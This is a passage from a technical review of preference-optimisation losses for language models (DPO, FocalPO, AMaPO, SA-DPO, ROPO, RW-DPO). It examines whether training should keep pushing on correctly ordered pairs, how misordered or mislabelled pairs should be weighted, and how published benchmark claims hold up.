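The judges differ in how much they favour large changes to the model. A summary has to be short and accurate, and a model that drifts too far soon fails at both. On AlpacaEval 2, the models start far behind GPT-4 Turbo, so a method that changes them more can gain more. The sentiment classifier favours large changes most, because it scores only tone.

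Model size could also be a factor. The clearest collapse was in a model with 770 million parameters, whereas the chat models had 7 or 8 billion. In the Pythia experiments, larger models were less prone to over-optimisation. If that trend continues, a stopping point would matter less for larger models, but Rafailov and colleagues couldn't test models with more than 6.9 billion parameters.

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of stopping at a margin. DPO and IPO also differ in how strongly they push on badly misordered pairs, and most newer methods change several things at once. In the closest comparisons, the effect is small. The hinge loss performed like DPO on the Pythia models and like CPO on the chat benchmarks, and removing the hard cut-off from SLIME reduced its performance only slightly. The main exception is IPO's stability on summarisation, but IPO also narrows gaps that have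 grown too wide.

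## Should training still push on pairs already in the right order?

When the loss stops at a margin, more of each training run goes to the pairs still in the wrong order. This helps only if the model can learn those pairs and learning them improves it. Researchers who have shifted weight between ordered and misordered pairs have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measure the order differently.

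### How many pairs stay in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of four public chat models on validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, using the models' own probabilities:

| Model | Accuracy by total log-probability | Accuracy per word | Ideal accuracy (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
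| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Guessing would score 50%. The totals score lower because preferred responses tend to be longer, and dividing by length brings the models only just above 50%.

The ideal accuracy is what a model would score at the exact optimum of DPO or RLHF. The table gives the median over a range of β. That optimum multiplies the reference model's odds for the preferred response by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who chose that response. With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this corrects any pair where the reference model favors the dispreferred response by less than 13.9 in log-probability. For pairs with unanimous raters, Chen and colleagues set p slightly below 1 to keep the factor finite, so the ideal accuracies depend partly on the value they chose.

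They also tracked how the order of 1,000 training pairs changed as they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three seeds for each model. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the misordered pairs had moved into the right order by the time the validation loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after that, when the model was already overfitting by the usual definition.

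Some pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order may never need correcting. Suppose the preferred response is 100 words longer than the other and each word has a log-probability of −1.5. The reference model then favours the shorter response by about 150 in total log-probability. At β = 0.1, reversing that order requires a reward gap above 15, which corresponds to a loss below about 0.0000003. A model can learn to write better answers without ever reversing the order. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to reverse were substantially longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones generally had less ambiguous preferences.

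### The case for giving misordered pairs less weight

If DPO hardly ever corrects a misordered pair, its push on such pairs may be wasted. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, therefore multiply the DPO loss by a power of the predicted preference p = σ(m), which gives

−p^γ log p.

Since p changes with the gap at the rate p(1 − p), the push is

(1 − p) × p^γ(1 + γ log p).

The factor 1 − p is DPO's own push, so p^γ(1 + γ log p) is the multiplier that FocalPO applies to it. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05 throughout:

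| Predicted preference p | Gap m | DPO push | Multiplier | FocalPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

The multiplier never exceeds 1, so FocalPO never pushes an ordered pair harder than DPO does. It only raises the weight of ordered pairs relative to misordered ones. Liu and colleagues first derived a version with (1 − p)^(−γ) in place of p^γ, which would have pushed about 7% harder at p = 0.9, but its gradients often became invalid numbers during training. They describe FocalPO's push as strongest near a gap of zero, but with γ = 0.05 the formula peaks at about m = −2.2, so moderately misordered pairs still get the strongest push.

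FocalPO also orders pairs differently from the result that motivated it. Chen and colleagues' result concerns the model's own probabilities, whereas p depends on the implicit reward, which is equal for both responses in every pair when training starts. FocalPO therefore has no misordered pairs to down-weight at that point.

The benchmark results favour FocalPO all the same. LC marks win rates with a correction for length:

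| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | 48.2% | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct, Arena-Hard | 33.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B base, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | 20.6% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B base, AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B base, Arena-Hard | 16.4% | 17.0% | 17.1% |

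FocalPO's lead of 6.5 points over DPO on the Llama model is too large to dismiss as sampling error on 805 prompts, but the reweighting doesn't easily explain it. Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model at β = 0.01, where any log-ratio gap between −50 and 50 gives a multiplier between 0.91 and 0.95. For such pairs, FocalPO is close to DPO with a 7% lower learning rate, and an optimiser like Adam largely cancels that reduction. The other five leads over DPO, of 0.7 to 2.3 points, could come from differences in tuning or between runs, and the published table doesn't report the spread between runs.

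Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite emphasis, multiplying the loss by (1 − p)^γ, and got worse results than with DPO. They used γ = 1, which multiplies the push by 1 − p − p log p. That factor is 1.13 at p = 0.1 and 0.19 at p = 0.9, so it raises the weight of the misordered pair relative to the ordered one by a factor of nearly 6, while FocalPO lowers it by a factor of only 1.25. A fair comparison would shift the weights equally far in both directions. Still, this version resembles a soft stop, since its push is only 0.02 at a gap of 2.2, so its worse results are weak evidence against dropping ordered pairs early.

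### The case for giving them more weight

Deng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same finding. They think DPO and SimPO update too much on pairs already in the right order and too little on misordered ones. Their method, AMaPO, keeps SimPO's score r, which is β times the difference in average log-probability per word, but replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on the rest of the batch.

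If μ is the average of r over the batch and s its standard deviation, training first computes for each pair

g = max(μ(μ − r)/s, 0).

The margin is βe^g if g is positive and zero otherwise, and the push is σ(margin − r). As in the other methods that put a margin inside the logistic loss, the push never reaches zero. Take a batch with μ = 1 and s = 1, and let β be 3, about the best value in their experiments:

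| Score r | Margin | Push without a margin | AMaPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deng and colleagues describe the zero margin as suppressing the gradient on ordered pairs. It does so only compared with SimPO, whose margin applies to every pair. A pair above the batch average still gets the ordinary logistic push. An ordered pair just below the average gets more than three times that push, a larger increase than the misordered pair gets. Whether a pair gets the margin depends on the batch average, not on whether the pair is in the right order. If the batch average is negative, as it could be early in training, the formula reverses and gives the margin to the pairs above the average.

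To test generalisation, Deng and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs in which both the prompts and the responses differed from the training distribution:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 67.4% | 75.9% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 base | 60.3% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Mistral instruct | 72.9% | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 instruct | 66.2% | 93.2% | 94.3% |

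AMaPO beats SimPO by 5 to 7 points on the Mistral models and by about 1 point on the Llama models. DPO trails by more, but that gap is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues treat ranking responses by total log-probability and by log-probability per word as the same, but the two rankings can differ. A 60-word response with a total log-probability of −60 scores higher per word than a 40-word response with −50, yet the model is less likely to write it. If Deng and colleagues measured accuracy using the per-word score, the test favours the methods that train on that score.

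Results on RM-Bench, a test of subtle preferences, suggest that giving extra weight to pairs in the wrong order helps only to a point. In the benchmark's hard cases, the better response has the worse style. With the Llama base model, DPO got 15.0% of these right, SimPO 23.3% and AMaPO 25.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so all three models still relied heavily on style.

AMaPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's for the four models. To see which parts of the method matter, Deng and colleagues removed them from the two Llama versions. Each entry gives the length-corrected win rate, followed by the MT-Bench score:

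| Version | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.3% / 6.5 | 46.1% / 7.2 |
| Without the zero margin | 22.3% / 6.6 | 48.6% / 6.7 |
| Without normalisation and exponential | 20.7% / 6.3 | 47.2% / 7.0 |

Without the zero margin, pairs above the batch average also get a positive margin, so training pushes harder on well-ordered pairs. With this change, the base model lost 4 points and the instruct model gained 2.5. The instruct model's gain is small enough to be chance, and its MT-Bench score fell, but its raw win rate also rose, from 41.3% to 45.0%. The ablation therefore supports Deng and colleagues' argument for the base model but not for the instruct model.

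FocalPO's largest gain was also on the Llama instruct model. In both studies, this model was trained on its own responses, which a reward model had ranked. If such preferences are more consistent, the ordered pairs are more trustworthy and further training on them is more useful. Two results are weak evidence for this, and the choice of reward model may matter more than either method. DPO scored 48.2% in Liu and colleagues' comparison and 40.3% in Deng and colleagues', which used a different reward model to label the pairs.

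### Does correct ranking require a margin?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) give a theoretical argument for continuing to widen the gap after a pair is in the right order. They prove that, for a certain kind of network, a model can get close to the lowest loss it could reach without ranking pairs nearly as well as it could.

The proof uses two responses so similar that no model under consideration can separate their scores by more than, say, 0.01. The lowest possible logistic loss on this pair is then 0.688. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but it hasn't ranked the pair at all. Since the limit on the separation can be made arbitrarily small, a nearly optimal loss can't guarantee the right order on every dataset.

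In their abstract, Mohri and Zhong make the stronger claim that training can bring the loss to zero and still leave many ranking errors. This can't happen with the logistic loss, because a misordered pair has a gap of zero or less and so a loss of at least 0.693. If the average loss is 0.1, the implicit reward misorders at most 14% of pairs. Their theorem is about how far the loss exceeds the best achievable loss, which can itself be high.

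The theorem also requires a limit on how far any model can separate the two responses. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohri and Zhong assume that a language model can scale up its outputs without limit. The theorem and this assumption can't both apply to the same models. If some model gets the pair right by 0.001, scaling its outputs a million times makes the gap 1,000, and a large enough factor would exceed any limit.

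Their remedy is to subtract a margin γ from the gap inside the loss, which leads to the bound

share of misordered pairs ≤ average of log(1 + e^(γ − m)) / log(1 + e^γ).

For a fixed set of scores, adding a margin doesn't tighten this bound on ordered pairs. If every pair has a gap of 1, the right-hand side rises from 0.45 with no margin to 0.62 with γ = 2. Any benefit from the margin has to come from training towards different scores.

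The argument supports widening the gap beyond a bare correct order to a finite margin, but not widening it forever. The same kind of bound holds for the hinge loss and for IPO, because both give every misordered pair at least some fixed loss. When a model's outputs are limited, Mohri and Zhong's theory favours the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³ with u = m − γ, over the logistic loss, and the cubic hinge stops pushing once u reaches 1. They also attribute IPO's robustness to its built-in target.

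Mohri and Zhong's own method, SA-DPO, does keep widening the gap indefinitely. It puts a margin inside the logistic loss, proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. They present this as relaxing the pressure on near-synonyms. It does so compared with a fixed margin, but DPO has no margin, so SA-DPO pushes at least as hard as DPO at any given gap. In a test on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, they count the lower loss as a success, but SA-DPO ended with a gap of about 6.3, compared with about 1.7 for DPO.

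On ordinary data, SA-DPO did improve the ranking of test pairs. These are accuracies for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, averaged over five runs:

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with distinct meanings | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Responses with similar meanings | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| The most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

A model trained with SA-DPO on another dataset also won 58.5% of matchups against one trained with DPO, with a ranking model as judge. Subtracting a margin raises the push on correctly ordered pairs proportionally more than on misordered ones, so these results are some of the better evidence that models can still learn from pairs already in the right order.

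Another of their experiments, on HH-RLHF with a margin of 1, probably measures accuracy on the training pairs rather than on fresh ones. Accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. If more than a quarter of the labels in that dataset are wrong, as Im and Li's sources estimate, no model should agree with 99.7% of the labels on fresh pairs. On the training pairs, these figures would show how fast each loss fits the labels, including the wrong ones.

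### Wide gaps in the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study the gap between the true scores of two responses. A model still orders a pair correctly if its estimate of the gap is off by less than the true gap, so ranking accuracy is at least the share of pairs for which this is true. The size of the error depends partly on what they call connectivity, which is high when the comparisons in the data tightly constrain the differences that matter on the test pairs.

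One simulation tested the effect of wide gaps using 16 items. A small random network generated the true scores, which lay between −1 and 1. A second dataset kept each ranking but spaced the scores evenly, so that no two were closer than 0.125. Comparisons were then simulated from both sets of scores, and a network was trained on each.

The network trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked considerably more pairs correctly. Its advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and was largest on pairs whose original scores were closest together.

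This result came from changing the data, so it doesn't show that a loss should aim for wide gaps. When two true scores differ by 0.02, the better response wins 50.5% of comparisons. At a difference of 0.125, it wins 53.1%. The narrower gap would require roughly 40 times as many comparisons to tell which response is better, using only comparisons between those two. Spacing the scores evenly made each label more informative, whereas adding a margin to the loss doesn't change the labels. The result is relevant to data collection, because a model learns a ranking faster from clear preferences than from close calls.

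Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The model trained on SHP learned the narrowest gaps but ranked new pairs better than the two trained mainly on safety comparisons, so a wide learned gap doesn't by itself mean good generalisation.

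### The relative margin and the raw gap

In a linear reward model, doubling all the weights doubles every gap but doesn't change the order of any pair, old or new. A wider gap can therefore help on new pairs only if it increases the relative margin, which is the gap divided by the length of the weight vector. Arguments for wide margins often confuse this relative margin with the absolute gap.

Suppose model A has a weight vector of length 1 and a gap of 2 on some pair, while model B has a weight vector of length 4 and a gap of 4. B has the wider raw gap, but its relative margin, the gap divided by the length of the weight vector, is only 1, compared with 2 for A. Suppose also that a similar new pair's features differ from the first pair's by a vector of length 1.5. This difference can change A's gap by at most 1.5, so the order stays the same, but it can change B's gap by as much as 6, which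 is enough to reverse the order.

Continued training on pairs already in the right order can improve the relative margin, because the weights of a linear model slowly turn towards the maximum-margin direction as the gaps grow. This is probably the best theoretical reason to keep training on them. For a reward model, the growth of the raw gap is a side effect that developers can undo. If all rewards double, doubling β leaves the optimum of RLHF unchanged.

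In DPO, the size of the raw gap affects what the model writes. In the running example, doubling h from 7 to 14 would turn odds of 148 to 1 into about 163,000 to 1. If every log-ratio gap doubled, the order of every pair by implicit reward would stay the same, but the model would write quite different, and possibly worse, answers.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one epoch and compared its ranking accuracy with its win rate on 500 training prompts. Both measures rose while the weights were close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. The researchers suspect that widening the gaps too much damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. The result fits the distinction between relative margin and raw gap, but it doesn't prove that the raw gap did the damage,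 because other things about the model were changing too.

One could test this by shrinking the gaps after training. Mixing the model's log-probabilities equally with the reference model's during generation roughly halves h, though mixing word by word only approximates this for whole responses. If long training improves what the model has learned but makes the gaps too large, the mixture should keep most of the ranking and write better than the unmixed model. If the mixture writes just as badly, something other than the size of the gaps is causing the damage.

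### A hard lesson or a wrong label?

Whether misordered pairs should get more weight depends mostly on why they stay misordered. If the model hasn't yet learned a correct label, it makes sense to give that pair the most weight, as DPO does, and it may make sense to give it even more, as AMaPO does. But if the label is wrong, this weighting trains the model most strongly on an error.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, argue that wrong labels are common enough to matter. They cite studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, for human and machine annotators alike. Their loss has a push proportional to

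(1 − p)(1 + αp), where α is at least 1.

With α = 3, the push peaks at about m = −0.7 and falls to three quarters of that peak for the most strongly contradicted labels. With a very large α, the push is proportional to p(1 − p), so a pair at p = 0.1 gets the same push as a pair at p = 0.9. Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the pairs with the highest losses.

But a high loss is an unreliable sign of a wrong label. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a model must be to DPO's optimum before wrong labels reliably have higher losses than right ones. If 30% of labels are flipped and the true preference probabilities are 60%, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum. Few models would be that close in the middle of training.

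*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately flipped labels can be detected, even when the true scores are known. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, any method for deciding whether it was flipped has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true gap. This minimum is 20% for a pair on which 80% of people agree and 45% for a pair on which 55% agree. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps that grow like log n, and log n is about 11 for 60,000 pairs.

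When fewer labels are wrong, the probability that a label contradicting the majority is an error changes, but errors are still hard to tell from real disagreement. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random and one label contradicts the majority. If 99% of people agree on the pair, there is a 96% chance that the label was flipped. If 80% agree, the chance is only 50%, since the annotator may have belonged to the minority. If 55% agree, it is 23%. In practice nobody knows these shares, and the model's estimates of them are least reliable on the pairs it hasn't learned.

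Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, starts from an ordinary DPO fit, then reduces the weight of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, and can reverse the most extreme ones. They fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped and report that the win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels grew. It was also higher than DPO's with no added flips. The original labels may already have contained errors that the method corrected, or giving contradicted pairs less weight may help for some other reason.

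Randomly flipped labels are a favourable test for such methods, because nothing about the responses predicts which labels are wrong. Real mistakes can follow a pattern. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer even when it is worse, a model will learn that habit from the data and rank the mislabelled pairs in the order their labels give, with wide gaps. A method that treats this agreement as evidence that the labels are correct would then reinforce the mistake.

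The proposed methods rest on different assumptions, which their experiments mostly don't test. FocalPO assumes that a misordered pair is too hard to be worth much effort, whether or not its label is right. AMaPO assumes that the label is right and the pair is learnable. ROPO and RW-DPO assume that a label is probably wrong if the model strongly favours the other response. SA-DPO takes the labels as given and assumes that the difference in meaning between two responses shows how large the gap between them should be. Robust DPO requires a good estimate of the overall share of wrong labels, but no judgement about individual pairs.

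Developers could test these assumptions by collecting new labels. After an ordinary DPO run, they could ask five new people to judge a sample of the pairs that are still misordered and a sample of those in the right order. If 80% of people prefer the same response in a pair, a majority of the five will pick it 94% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, that falls to 59%, so close calls would need a separate group. Developers would also have to balance response length between the groups, since a pair can look misordered just because the preferred response is long.

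The next step would be to retrain from the same starting model several times, changing the weight of one group at a time by the same factor. If reducing the weight of misordered pairs helped only where the new judges overturned the label, FocalPO's advantage would come from discounting labeling mistakes, and cleaner data would remove it. If it also helped where the judges confirmed the label, training on some correct labels in this way would do more harm than good. If extra weight on the confirmed pairs improved the model's answers, Deng and colleagues would be right about misordered pairs.

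A test would compare runs that keep the logistic push on correctly ordered pairs with runs that drop it beyond a set gap, at several values of β and at matched distances from the reference model. Without that matching, a run that drops the push might do better just because it stayed closer to the reference model. Judges should compare the runs' answers to new prompts, because ranking accuracy could improve while the writing gets worse.
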